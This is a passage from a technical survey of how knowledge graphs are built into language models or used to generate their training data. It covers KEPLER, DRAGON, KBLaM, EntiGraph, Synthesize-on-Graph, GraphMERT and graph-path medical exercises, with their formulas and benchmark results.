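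L_graph = −log σ(γ − d_true) − log σ(d_false − γ)

The margin γ was 4 in the version for language tasks. The first term is then −log σ(3), or about 0.05, and the second is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. Almost all of the loss comes from Rome. If training moved Rome to (−1, 3), its distance would be 7 and the second term would also fall to 0.05. KEPLER can do this only by changing how the encoder reads the article about Rome, so the graph's facts affect the same weights that process ordinary text. The full loss adds the usual one for predicting hidden words:

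L = L_graph + L_text

In this scheme, following a path through the graph means adding vectors. If "capital of" leads from Florence to Tuscany, then Dante plus "place of birth" plus "capital of" should end near Tuscany. One weakness is that the score draws everyone born in Florence towards the same point, (1, 3) in this example. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried a variant that computes the subject's vector from the subject's and relation's descriptions together. It was better at predicting missing links but worse at classifying relations in text.

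### DRAGON: a text encoder and a graph network together

Yasunaga and colleagues gave their model, DRAGON, a passage and part of the graph together. A program links the names in the passage to nodes, adds nodes that connect them within two hops, and keeps up to 200 nodes with all the links between them. The first 19 layers process only the text. In each of the next five, a text layer updates the words while a graph neural network updates every node using its neighbours. One special token and one special node then exchange information, which the next layer can spread through the text and the graph.

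The program hides 15 percent of the words and 15 percent of the links, and the model predicts both. In one example, the passage mentions a round brush, and the graph's path from "round brush" to "art supply" helps the model fill in the hidden words "art supplies". The text can also help the model predict links, since a passage about using a round brush on hair is a clue to a missing link between "round brush" and "hair". The main version trained on 6 gigabytes of books and ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with 800,000 nodes. A second version used medical abstracts and UMLS.

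### What the three systems improved

The table compares each system with a text-only model. ERNIE's baseline is ordinary BERT. The baselines for KEPLER and the general version of DRAGON are fairer, because they are RoBERTa models trained further on the same text without the graph. The first four rows give F-scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others give percentages of correct answers.

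| System | Test | Ability tested | Text only | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | FewRel | Relation classification | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| ERNIE | Open Entity | Entity typing | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| KEPLER | TACRED | Relation classification | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| KEPLER | Open Entity | Entity typing | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| KEPLER | LAMA, Wikidata relations | Factual recall | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| DRAGON | OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 64.9 | 72.0 |
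| DRAGON | MedQA | Medical exam questions | 44.6 | 47.5 |

In relation classification, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and decides which relation the sentence expresses between them. In entity typing, it labels a name in a sentence as a person, an organisation or another type. The evidence for both tasks is in the sentence, so a better score means better reading and does not show that the model has stored more facts. Zhang and colleagues did not test factual recall.

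KEPLER's results on recall are weak. The original RoBERTa, without further training, scored 24.7 percent on LAMA's Wikidata relations, so KEPLER only regained what its baseline had lost through extra training on text. BERT, which is no larger, scored 31.1 percent. Wang, Gao and colleagues suspect that the models' different vocabularies explain that gap. KEPLER did improve clearly on LAMA's questions from Wikipedia passages, from 8.0 to 14.3 percent. It also improved from 46.8 to 48.9 on TACRED when the researchers hid everything in each sentence except the two names, which forces the model to rely on what it has stored about them. There was little sign of a special benefit for long-tail entities, as the gain was 0.6 points for the rarest fifth of entities and between 0.1 and 0.4 points for the others.

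DRAGON shows the largest gains, especially on questions that need some reasoning. Its accuracy on questions with a negation was 75.2 percent, against 61.7 percent for the text-only model. DRAGON also receives a piece of the graph with each test question, so these scores do not measure parametric knowledge. An older system with the same architecture, which used the graph only during fine-tuning and testing, scored 66.9 percent on OpenBookQA. DRAGON scored 67.2 percent when pretrained to predict only hidden words, and 72.0 percent when pretrained to predict hidden links as well. Link prediction therefore seems to matter more than having the graph available.

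Yasunaga and colleagues also tested whether building in the graph's structure helps. They turned the same pieces of graph into template sentences, added them to the passages and trained the model only to predict hidden words. This version scored 70.1 percent on OpenBookQA and 74.7 percent on CommonsenseQA, while the full model scored 72.0 and 76.0 percent. The structure helped, but the template sentences alone produced about three quarters of the full model's gain over the text-only model on OpenBookQA and about four fifths on CommonsenseQA.

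### Why large generative models mostly went without

Developers rarely publish their reasons for leaving out a design, so any explanation is partly inferred. Four reasons are plausible, and researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others.

Entity linking is slow and error-prone. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that ERNIE's linker took 780 seconds on TACRED's training set, while one round of fine-tuning took 730. On medical sentences, adding ERNIE's entity vectors to RoBERTa lowered accuracy from 64.7 to 54.4 percent in one setting. The researchers blame the linker and the Wikidata vectors, neither of which suits medicine, but they did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from linking mistakes.

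The added architecture also slows the model down. ERNIE took 194 seconds to process sentences that KEPLER, which runs exactly like RoBERTa, processed in 152. The architecture is also awkward to combine with text generation. An encoder receives the whole passage at once, so every name can be linked in advance, but a generative model writes one token at a time, and an entity can't be linked before it is written. DRAGON cannot generate text, and its paper leaves that extension to future work. But neither the linker nor the architecture can explain why developers of large models passed over KEPLER, which needs no linker and has no extra layers when in use.

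Training compute is a better explanation in KEPLER's case. TransE looks up stored vectors, but KEPLER has to read a description of up to 512 tokens for each entity in a triple. This limited its training to one false triple for each true one, against 64 for TransE, and 30 passes through the graph, against 1,000. As a result, KEPLER ranked the right entity first for 10.5 percent of missing links and TransE for 17.0 percent. With only one false triple per true one, TransE fell to 1.8 percent, so the restriction matters a great deal. KEPLER is a small model, and none of the three papers tests one with more than 360 million parameters, so it is unknown how the compute required and the benefit would change at a larger scale.

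Finally, better text training can make the graph unnecessary. Wang, Gao and colleagues rebuilt ERNIE on RoBERTa and found that its advantage disappeared. On TACRED, RoBERTa scored 70.7 with or without ERNIE's additions, and on Open Entity the additions lowered its score from 75.4 to 74.9. The creators of a competing system ran this test, but it is the most direct one available. Model size also helped, as the larger version of BERT scored 70.1 on TACRED without a graph, compared with 68.0 for the original ERNIE. Even where gains remained, their source was uncertain, because *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) found that random facts worked as well as matched ones. None of these studies compared the same graph method on small and very large models, so the claim that its gains shrink with model size remains untested.

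### Graph facts as vectors in a frozen model

Recent methods avoid most of the training computation by freezing the language model's weights and training a much smaller network to convert graph facts into vectors that the model can already process. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses fixed graph embeddings, as ERNIE did, and trains a small layer to convert an entity's vector into an input for a generative model.

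*ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) converts an entity's surroundings into vectors as well. When a prompt mentions Albert Einstein, an entity linker finds his node in Wikidata and a program fetches up to 100 neighbouring entities with their relations. A trained network weights and combines these neighbours into 1 to 20 vectors, which go into the prompt directly after the name. The language model processes them like ordinary token vectors. Since the vectors depend only on the entity, a developer can compute them once for the whole graph and store them in a table.

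The team trained ConceptFormer with a frozen copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has about 0.1 billion parameters. The training task was to complete sentences about an entity, such as one about Einstein's walrus moustache, using 21.5 million synthetic sentences and then sentences from Wikipedia. No subject of a test sentence had been the subject of a training sentence. The table gives the percentage of test sentences for which every token of the right answer ranked first among the model's predictions (top 1) or in the first ten (top 10).

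| Model and source of facts | Synthetic, top 1 | Synthetic, top 10 | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B, no facts | 1.3 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| GPT-2 0.1B, facts as text | 8.3 | 41.3 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 0.1B, 15 vectors | 16.2 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-2 0.3B, facts as text | 21.5 | 59.9 | 30.5 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, no facts | 4.1 | 24.5 | 39.3 | 73.0 |
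| LLaMA-2 7B, facts as text | 25.6 | 72.2 | 55.3 | 90.6 |

On Wikipedia sentences, fifteen ConceptFormer vectors helped the smallest GPT-2 far more than the same facts written as text. The text took 130 tokens on average and up to 800 for famous subjects. Part of this advantage may arise because ConceptFormer had trained on sentences of the same kind and the text baseline had not. The smallest GPT-2 is also poor at using facts in its prompt. A model three times as large did much better with text, and LLaMA-2 with text had the best scores in every column of the results table. On questions from WebQSP, a set of real search queries, ten vectors raised GPT-2's top-1 score from zero to 7.6 percent, still far below specialised systems.

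In *KoRe*, Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano (2026) tried a similar method on a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which they left almost entirely frozen. KoRe describes an entity's surroundings with 20 codes from a learned list of 128. On the synthetic sentences, the model's top-1 score was 3.8 percent without facts, 28.1 with KoRe and 33.9 with the facts as text. The prompts averaged 70 tokens with KoRe and 252 with text. For a model that handles text well, the vectors therefore shorten the prompt but give somewhat lower accuracy than text.

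### KBLaM: a knowledge base inside attention

ConceptFormer requires identifying the entity a question is about. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the whole knowledge base available at once and lets the language model select from it. The system comes from Microsoft Research, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

It works through attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In each attention layer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. KBLaM adds one key and one value for each triple. A sentence encoder turns "The place of birth of Dante Alighieri" into the key and "Florence" into the value, and trained linear maps convert both into the form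 that each layer uses. With M triples, the output for the nth token is

yₙ = [Σₘ exp(aₙₘ) ṽₘ + Σᵢ exp(bₙᵢ) vᵢ] / [Σₘ exp(aₙₘ) + Σᵢ exp(bₙᵢ)]

Here aₙₘ measures how well the token's query matches the key of triple m, and ṽₘ is that triple's value. The terms bₙᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding quantities for the tokens up to the nth. With no triples, the formula reduces to ordinary attention. Thousands of triples would outweigh the question, so KBLaM scales down their total weight as M grows.

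In KBLaM, the triples do not attend to one another. This keeps the computation proportional to their number and lets an editor correct a fact by replacing a single key and value. But it also drops the links between facts, which were the original reason for building a graph into the model. The KBLaM paper leaves multi-hop questions to future work.

The researchers trained the linear maps and a set of additional query weights for a frozen Llama 3 8B on 120,000 triples, each giving the description, objectives or purpose of an invented entity. They used invented triples so that the maps would learn to translate between the two kinds of vector rather than memorise facts. The system could use more than 10,000 triples on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, whereas putting all the triples into the prompt as text ran out of memory beyond 200.

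On other invented triples, KBLaM's answers were about as good as when the triples were given as text in the prompt. On triples that a program had extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron, its answers were worse, though still better than with no facts. The attention weights usually identified the right triple, so a user can check which fact an answer relied on. KBLaM also learned to decline questions that the knowledge base could not answer. As the knowledge base grew, KBLaM began to decline answerable questions too, but more slowly than the model with the text prompt.

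Wang, Isazawa and colleagues acknowledge that encoding a value as a single fixed-length vector can lose its exact wording. That is acceptable for a product description but a serious problem for names and numbers, which make up much of a graph like Wikidata. They also did not compare KBLaM with ordinary retrieval, which would put only a few relevant triples into the prompt and so not run out of memory.

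Ten thousand triples is a tiny fraction of Wikidata. Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, extend the method to a billion triples in less than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. They group the keys into clusters and the clusters into larger clusters, so the model can discard most of the graph before it compares individual facts. With three levels, the computation grows with the cube root of the number of triples, which is 1,000 for a billion triples. They also attribute KBLaM's trouble with unfamiliar data to its narrow training set, and make their own training questions from the much more varied relations of a real graph. They report better results than KBLaM, text prompts and retrieval. At this size, though, searching the clusters is a form of retrieval on the model's internal vectors.

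## The case for using a graph to generate training text from documents

The methods described so far start from a finished graph. A company that wants a model to know its own reports usually has only the documents, and often few of them. Training a model directly on a small collection teaches it little. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, but a specialised document may state it only once.

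They compare this with learning mathematics. Models learn linear algebra well because the web has lecture notes, forum discussions and program code about it as well as textbooks. A new field might have only a few textbooks. The researchers therefore have a language model write the missing material, then continue pretraining a model on it. They argue that paraphrasing the textbooks would not be enough, because lecture notes and forum answers also explain connections that textbooks leave readers to work out. A graph of the entities in a document provides a list of connections to write about.

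This approach uses the graph to plan the training text. The model is trained only on ordinary prose, so it needs no entity linker or extra layers. Supporters also say the approach can save money for an organisation whose staff ask many questions about the same documents, because it pays for the training once instead of paying to process long passages in every prompt.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, handles one document at a time and uses two prompts. In response to the first, a language model lists the important entities in the document, including people, places and concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, these might include "linear space", "vector" and "singular value decomposition". The second prompt contains the whole document and two or three of the listed entities, and the model analyses how they are related in that document. For "linear space" and "vector",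 it might write that a vector is an element of a linear space.

The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of entities. A list of n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and 60 give 1,770. There are also 4,060 ways to choose three entities out of 30. Repeated paraphrasing has no such list of combinations, so the only option is to give the model the same instruction again and hope for a different result.

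The method takes a lot of compute because each request includes the source document. Covering every pair and every group of three among 30 entities takes 4,495 requests. For a 5,000-token document, the writing model would read more than 22 million tokens.

EntiGraph's graph also has much less structure than Wikidata, because the program does not extract labelled relations or store triples. It pairs each entity with the others, whether or not the document connects them, and leaves the writing model to find a relation.

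### The QuALITY experiment

QuALITY is a reading test based on 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, averaging about 5,000 tokens each. Yang, Band and colleagues used its 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, adding the title and author of the article or book to each question so that it made sense without the text. GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text, 350 times as much. The researchers then continued pretraining Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3 8B, on two passes through this text. They mixed in general web text so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

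The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the Llama models could search the articles, while the GPT models received the whole relevant article.

| Model | No access to the articles | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 51.3 | 86.1 |

When tested without access to the articles, Llama 3 8B scored 16.7 points higher after training on the generated text, and it beat GPT-4, which had written that text. Training on the original articles instead made Llama 3 8B slightly worse than before. The researchers suggest that the articles were too narrow a range of text to train on and stated each fact in too few ways.

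A third version of the model, trained on paraphrases that GPT-4 Turbo produced from three fixed prompts, improved much more slowly as the amount of text grew. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, when EntiGraph was already clearly ahead at the same size, so it is unknown how well 455 million tokens of paraphrases would have worked. EntiGraph did little for factual recall when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, reran it on Wikipedia with the same training budget as the other methods tested.

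Retrieval raised the original Llama model's score by 20.9 points, so EntiGraph training provided 80 percent of that benefit. Retrieval was a rather weak baseline, because the model still answered two in five questions wrongly even though the search program found a passage from the right article for 99.6 percent of them. GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent, which shows that the articles contain the answers to most of the questions. The main limit was therefore how well an 8-billion-parameter model could use the passages, or whether the passages came from the right part of the article. Combining EntiGraph training with retrieval added about 2 points to retrieval alone.

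Yang, Band and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and asked it to summarize articles, giving only each article's title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, checked them against the article and judged which were important. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added claims that were true and important, along with a small number of false ones. The EntiGraph model could also compare two articles by the same journalist, one on American dentistry and one on the film *Fight Club*, although no EntiGraph text discusses two articles together.

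### Checks on the writing model

There is good evidence that most of the gain comes from the articles and not from knowledge that Llama 3 8B absorbed from GPT-4 Turbo, the much stronger model that wrote the training text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis that develops the earlier paper, reports a test in which the writer was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model in training. Accuracy was lower for every amount of generated text but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it still exceeded GPT-4's score without the articles. EntiGraph also beat paraphrasing when the weaker model wrote both.

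The thesis also measures how much wording the generated text shares with the source article. In EntiGraph's text, 0.24 percent of eight-token sequences also occurred in the source, compared with 0.51 percent for paraphrases. For four-token sequences, the figures were 3.66 and 3.04 percent. Both methods used largely new wording, so variety of wording probably does not explain EntiGraph's advantage, and the choice of what to write about is a likelier reason.

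To check accuracy, the researchers themselves labelled 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph text. About 53 percent were subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The source article supported 94.4 percent of the rest, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.9 to 98.6 percent. That is a good rate for generated text, but 455 million tokens would still contain many unsupported statements. Yang expects more errors with harder material, such as research papers.

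A smaller experiment applied EntiGraph to 15 transcripts of Coursera lectures on technical subjects such as machine learning. EntiGraph generated up to 32 million tokens from the 124,000 in the transcripts, and accuracy on the course exams rose from 48.3 to 53.9 percent. The gain is smaller than on QuALITY, and the comparison with paraphrasing is weak because only one model trained on paraphrases gave answers in a format the scoring program could reliably read.

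### Why accuracy grows as it does

On QuALITY, each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of points to accuracy, which was still rising at 455 million tokens. Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. If one sentence relates A to B and another relates B to C, a language model may learn both relations without learning how A relates to C. EntiGraph generates text about A and C directly, so the connection is stated. The language model in the SKILL experiment had shown the same weakness with film facts.

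The mathematical model has V entities. For each ordered pair of entities (x, y), the source contains a relation from x to y with probability p = λ/V, so an entity has about λ outgoing relations. The language model memorises every relation in its training text and infers no others. Its accuracy is the share of all V(V − 1) ordered pairs whose relation it has memorised, which is about p after training on the source.

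Each step of writing then works as follows:

1. The program draws an ordered pair (x, y) at random.
2. It searches the source's relations for a chain that leads from x to y.
3. If there is one, the new text states how x relates to y and to every entity along the chain. If there is none, the program writes nothing.

For example, the source may link the Divine Comedy to Dante, Dante to Florence and Florence to Tuscany. If the program draws the Divine Comedy and Tuscany, the new text connects the poem to Florence and to Tuscany, which the source linked to it only indirectly.

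Only pairs with a chain between them can ever be learned, and this sets a ceiling on accuracy. When V is large and λ is greater than 1, the share of such pairs is close to

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

ρ is the probability that the chains from a given entity soon run out. The square arises because x must lead to a large part of the graph and y must be reachable from a large part of it. When λ falls from 3 to 1.5, ρ rises from about 0.06 to about 0.42, and C falls from about 0.88 to about 0.34. EntiGraph can therefore derive far fewer links between entities from a source that connects them sparsely.

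The speed of learning differs from pair to pair. The program states the relation between x and z whenever it draws x with an end point whose chain passes through z or stops there. If there are k such end points, the chance of this in one step is k/(V(V − 1)), so the probability that the relation is still missing after t steps is

(1 − k/(V(V − 1)))ᵗ

With 100 entities there are 9,900 ordered pairs. A relation with k = 50 has an even chance of appearing within about 137 steps, but one with k = 1 needs about 6,900. Close connections, through which many chains pass, therefore tend to appear early and remote ones late. Averaging over all pairs gives

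Acc(t) ≈ p + C [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

where μ(k) is the share of connected pairs with a given k, and aₖ = k/(V(V − 1)). Accuracy first grows in proportion to the amount of text, because nearly every new text adds something. It then slows to roughly logarithmic growth as the program repeats itself more often, and finally levels off near the ceiling. On this account, the QuALITY results belong to the middle phase.

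The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, but this only modestly supports the explanation, because the formula has enough adjustable terms to fit many curves that rise and flatten. The researchers also note that the logarithm is a convenient choice for the middle phase and that other slowing curves would satisfy their result.

The mathematical model assumes that training on the source once teaches a language model every relation the source states. This conflicts with the experiment, in which training Llama 3 8B on the original articles made it worse. The mathematical model may explain why writing out connections helps, but it omits the need to train on the same fact in many forms, which was the original reason for generating text.

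### Joining facts across documents

EntiGraph never pairs entities from different documents. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this misses. According to one document, a company had a good year and its accounts receivable, the money customers owe it, grew by 35 percent. According to another, growth above 30 percent carries a special risk of bad debt. A reader needs both documents to see a reason for caution about the company.

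The SoG method has a language model list the entities in every paragraph of the collection. Two entities are neighbours in the graph if they appear in the same paragraph, and an index records which paragraphs mention each entity. Starting from an entity and one of its paragraphs, the program moves to neighbouring entities and picks the paragraphs about them that are closest in meaning to the first one, often from other documents. The program favours paths through the entities it has used least, which gives long-tail entities more coverage.

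GPT-4o mini then turns each path into a story of cause and effect, with a question about the whole chain and a step-by-step answer. If the paths still cover some entities too little, the program pairs paragraphs for those entities at random and asks for a comparison of each pair.

Jiang and colleagues tested SoG with Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require evidence from several news articles. The model answered without access to the articles, and its accuracy rose from 55.3 percent to 70.9 percent with 1.5 times as much synthetic training text as source text, and to 74.1 percent with 4.5 times as much. EntiGraph's text helped much less, and its benefit levelled off or declined beyond 1.5 times the source. On QuALITY, where each question concerns one article, SoG did slightly worse than EntiGraph.

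This supports combining information across documents when the questions also span documents. However, SoG's text includes questions with worked answers and EntiGraph's does not, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering. The amounts of text were also far smaller than the amount behind EntiGraph's QuALITY gains, which was 350 times as much text as the source. Longer paths did not help either, as one-hop paths gave 74.0 percent and three-hop paths 69.3 percent with 4.5 times as much text as the source.

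Retrieval alone raised the original model to 73.5 percent, about the same as SoG training. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent, whereas combining EntiGraph training with retrieval had worked slightly better than either alone. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the drop. They do not mention mixing general text into the training data, and leaving it out may have made their model worse at using passages in a prompt.

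### Choosing facts the model does not know well

EntiGraph and SoG write about a document's contents without checking what the model already knows. *GraphGen* (2025) extracts a detailed graph from the source text and uses it to write questions and answers for fine-tuning, giving priority to facts on which the model's confidence is unreliable. It identifies them with expected calibration error. In its usual form, this measure sorts N answers into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

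ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers but only 60 percent of them are correct, the gap for that group is 30 points. A model that often answers wrongly can still have a small gap if its confidence is equally low, so the measure detects misplaced confidence more directly than missing knowledge. GraphGen also uses each fact's neighbourhood in the graph to write multi-hop questions in varied styles.

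GraphGen outperformed conventional ways of generating training data on tests of specialised knowledge that models answered without retrieval. In a plant science example on the project's software page, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a model scored 65.9 on SeedBench, against 51.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is weak evidence for the graph's value, because up to half of the new model's fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. The model also improved on competition mathematics, which suggests that the other data mattered.

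Facts can also be grouped without a graph. *EmbGen* (2026) groups material whose embeddings are close together and generates questions and answers from each group.

### Errors in extracted graphs

A model that extracts a graph from documents can omit facts, add relations the text does not support, or label one entity as another. The consequences of these errors depend on how the next program uses the graph.

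Graphs extracted from documents often omit facts. Thoughtworks' *Scaling knowledge graph construction through synthetic data generation and distillation* reports that smaller models produce incomplete and inconsistent graphs from whole documents, and attributes this to a lack of good training examples. In the AFCS study, an extractor that read each page in a single pass found only 48.7 percent of the facts in lists and tables, while one with separate prompts for these parts found 82.4 percent. If EntiGraph's first prompt misses an entity, no text will focus on it, however many the program generates.

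Invented relations come partly from the prompts. EntiGraph prompts the model to relate entities even when they have little to do with each other. SoG's main prompt calls for a causal story about paragraphs that may be linked only by a chain of names. A model that follows this instruction too closely will present a coincidence as a cause, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

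A graph that spans many documents is especially likely to merge different entities that share a name. If a program treats Florence in Tuscany and Florence in Alabama as one node, a path can lead from Dante to a factory in Alabama, and the model writing the training text will receive both paragraphs as parts of one story. The program can also make the opposite mistake and create two nodes for one entity that has different names, which hides real connections. EntiGraph largely avoids both problems by staying within one document, where a name usually has a single meaning.

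Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, measured the reliability of graphs extracted from medical papers about diabetes. Their 80-million-parameter model learns from about 100 million tokens of selected text and a small expert-made graph with at least 100 or so triples for each relation. It trains by filling in hidden words and hidden graph nodes, then proposes new triples that a reader can trace to their source sentences. They compared its graph with one from a general language model with 32 billion parameters.

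The main measure was FActScore, which researchers first used for long generated texts. It divides a text into atomic facts and gives the share that a reliable source supports. For a graph, the triples take the place of the atomic facts:

FActScore = supported triples / all triples in the graph

A second measure, ValidityScore, concerns whether the triples use relations in ways that fit the field's formal definitions. The results, in percent, were:

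| Measure | GraphMERT | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.8 | 40.2 |
| FActScore after cleaning | 76.9 | 55.6 |
| ValidityScore | 68.7 | 43.0 |

Belova and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on graphs from general language models in fields such as medicine or law. Their results support this for the model they tested, since most of its triples failed the test before cleaning. GraphMERT's graph did much better, but still had support for only about seven in ten triples. GraphMERT's lead in ValidityScore is less surprising, because it had learned from an expert graph how each relation should be used. Neither measure counts missing facts, so a graph with only a few triples, all of them correct, would score 100 percent.

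Filtering can remove some of the errors, but it cannot restore facts that the extractor missed. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes GraphJudge, a method that fine-tunes language models to recognise and discard bad triples.

These error rates matter most when someone turns an extracted graph into sentences, as Agarwal and colleagues did with Wikidata, because every false triple then becomes a false sentence in the training text. EntiGraph is less affected by these errors because its writing model is given the source document and needs only the entities' names from the graph. This may be one reason why the source supported 94 percent of EntiGraph's factual sentences, although stories and journalism are also easier to read correctly than medical papers.

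## The case for teaching reasoning with paths through a graph

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) argue in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* that language models get too little practice in combining a field's basic facts. A medical student, by contrast, learns that diabetes can damage the kidneys and that kidney disease can cause anaemia, then practises on patients in whom both facts matter. The researchers describe ordinary pretraining as top-down because a model picks up general patterns from a vast mixture of text, which seldom sets out a field's basic facts and how they combine. They believe expertise grows from the bottom up, as when a student works through a textbook from the foundational chapters to the advanced ones.

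They consider a knowledge graph a good source of such lessons because each triple is a basic fact and a path through several triples is a more complex idea. One of their examples starts with the triple (methane, contains bond, C–H bond). The next triples add that a C–H bond is a type of sigma bond and that a sigma bond is a single covalent bond. A program can turn this path into a question about methane that requires all three facts. The path's length sets how many facts the question needs, and the path itself supplies a known chain of reasoning, so nobody has to write or mark the exercises by hand.

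The argument is also that a model specialising in one field can be fairly small, so it needs less energy to train and run. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) repeats this argument, and Dedhia and colleagues imagine general intelligence arising from many such models passing problems to one another. They define "superintelligence" as outperforming the best human experts in one field, but so far they and their successors at Princeton have compared their models only with other models.

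### From a path to an exercise

Dedhia and colleagues used a graph of 9,958 nodes and 44,561 links, which earlier researchers had built from the disease part of UMLS and a drug database. They left out relations that merely classify things, such as "is a subtype of", to avoid questions about terminology. Their program makes each exercise as follows:

1. It picks a starting node at random, with a probability proportional to 1/(f + 1), where f is how often earlier exercises have used the node. An unused node is therefore six times as likely to come up as one used five times.
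2. It picks a path length of one, two or three hops and takes that many random steps through the graph without returning to a node.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives the path and writes a short patient case with a question and four possible answers. A filter removes badly formatted questions and those with near-identical options.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, receives the question and the path and writes a step-by-step explanation. Its instructions forbid it to mention that it was given the path.
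5. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, check the answer and the explanation against the path. The program keeps the exercise only if both approve.

The starting probabilities give rarely used nodes more coverage, much as verbalising every triple once does for rare facts. The researchers stopped at three hops because longer paths often included weak or meaningless relations, and they saved the few good longer paths for their test.

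Even a short path can be a poor chain of reasoning. One training exercise follows a path from Au-Kline syndrome to drooping eyelids, then to Turner syndrome, which may also cause them, and finally to an increased angle at the elbow, another possible sign of Turner syndrome. The question describes a 16-year-old girl with drooping eyelids, mild developmental delay and frequent infections, and asks which other sign is most likely. The marked answer is the elbow angle. However, drooping eyelids do not imply Turner syndrome, and another option, a webbed neck and short stature, is also typical of it. The explanation acknowledges this but justifies the elbow angle as the more common sign, although the path contains no information about frequency. Both checking models approved the exercise.

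The finished set had 24,000 exercises, with explanations of about 1,100 tokens each. The researchers used it to fine-tune QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned step by step, and named the result QwQ-Med-3. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### ICD-Bench

Dedhia and colleagues used the same program to make their test, ICD-Bench. It has 3,675 questions in 15 categories from the International Classification of Diseases, such as disorders of the nervous system. Each category has 100 two-hop, 100 three-hop, 30 four-hop and 15 five-hop questions.

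QwQ-Med-3 scored 10 to 20 points higher than other open models. It also outscored OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written QwQ-Med-3's explanations using the paths. The comparison with these two was uneven because QwQ-Med-3 could take a majority vote over several attempts, while they each had only one.

A more informative experiment compared exercises with paths of different lengths. With 8,000 exercises and the same training compute, three-hop exercises produced a better model than one-hop exercises, and an equal mix of one, two and three hops did better still. Expanding the mix to 24,000 exercises helped less than adding longer paths had. On the hardest questions, the model trained only on three-hop exercises beat the one trained on the mix. This is some evidence that practice with longer paths teaches more than practice with single facts, although each three-hop exercise also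 exposes the model to more facts.

Another analysis looked at the models' written reasoning. The original QwQ-32B often mentioned the facts on a two-hop path and still chose the wrong answer, which suggests that it could recall the facts but not combine them. After training, models mentioned the facts more often and used them more successfully.

However, Dedhia and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the number of hops in the path behind a question and how often QwQ-32B answered it correctly. One likely reason is that a reader can often answer a multiple-choice question without following the whole path. This weakens the idea that a graph supplies exercises of graded difficulty and makes scores on four- and five-hop questions harder to interpret.

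### A reward made from the path

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate another model's explanations. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer gives no credit for good intermediate steps, and paying experts to mark those steps is expensive. A program can instead compare the model's reasoning with the graph path on which the question is based.

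They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 19,660 exercises and used another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The total reward for an attempt is

R = R_answer + R_path

where R_answer is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. To compute R_path, the program collects the set T(P) of tokens in the names of the entities on the path, and the set T(r) of tokens in the model's reasoning. It then calculates

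coverage = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × I, 1.5)

Here I is 1 if at least two path tokens appear in the reasoning and 0 otherwise. Kansal and Jha describe this as requiring two different entities, though the formula counts tokens. They also reduce the path reward if the text is repetitive.

Suppose the names on a path contain eight tokens, and the reasoning includes five of them, from at least two entities. The coverage is 5/8, so the path reward is 1.2 × 0.625 + 0.3 = 1.05 before any penalty for repetition. The total reward is 1.15 if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The table compares this example with two extreme cases.

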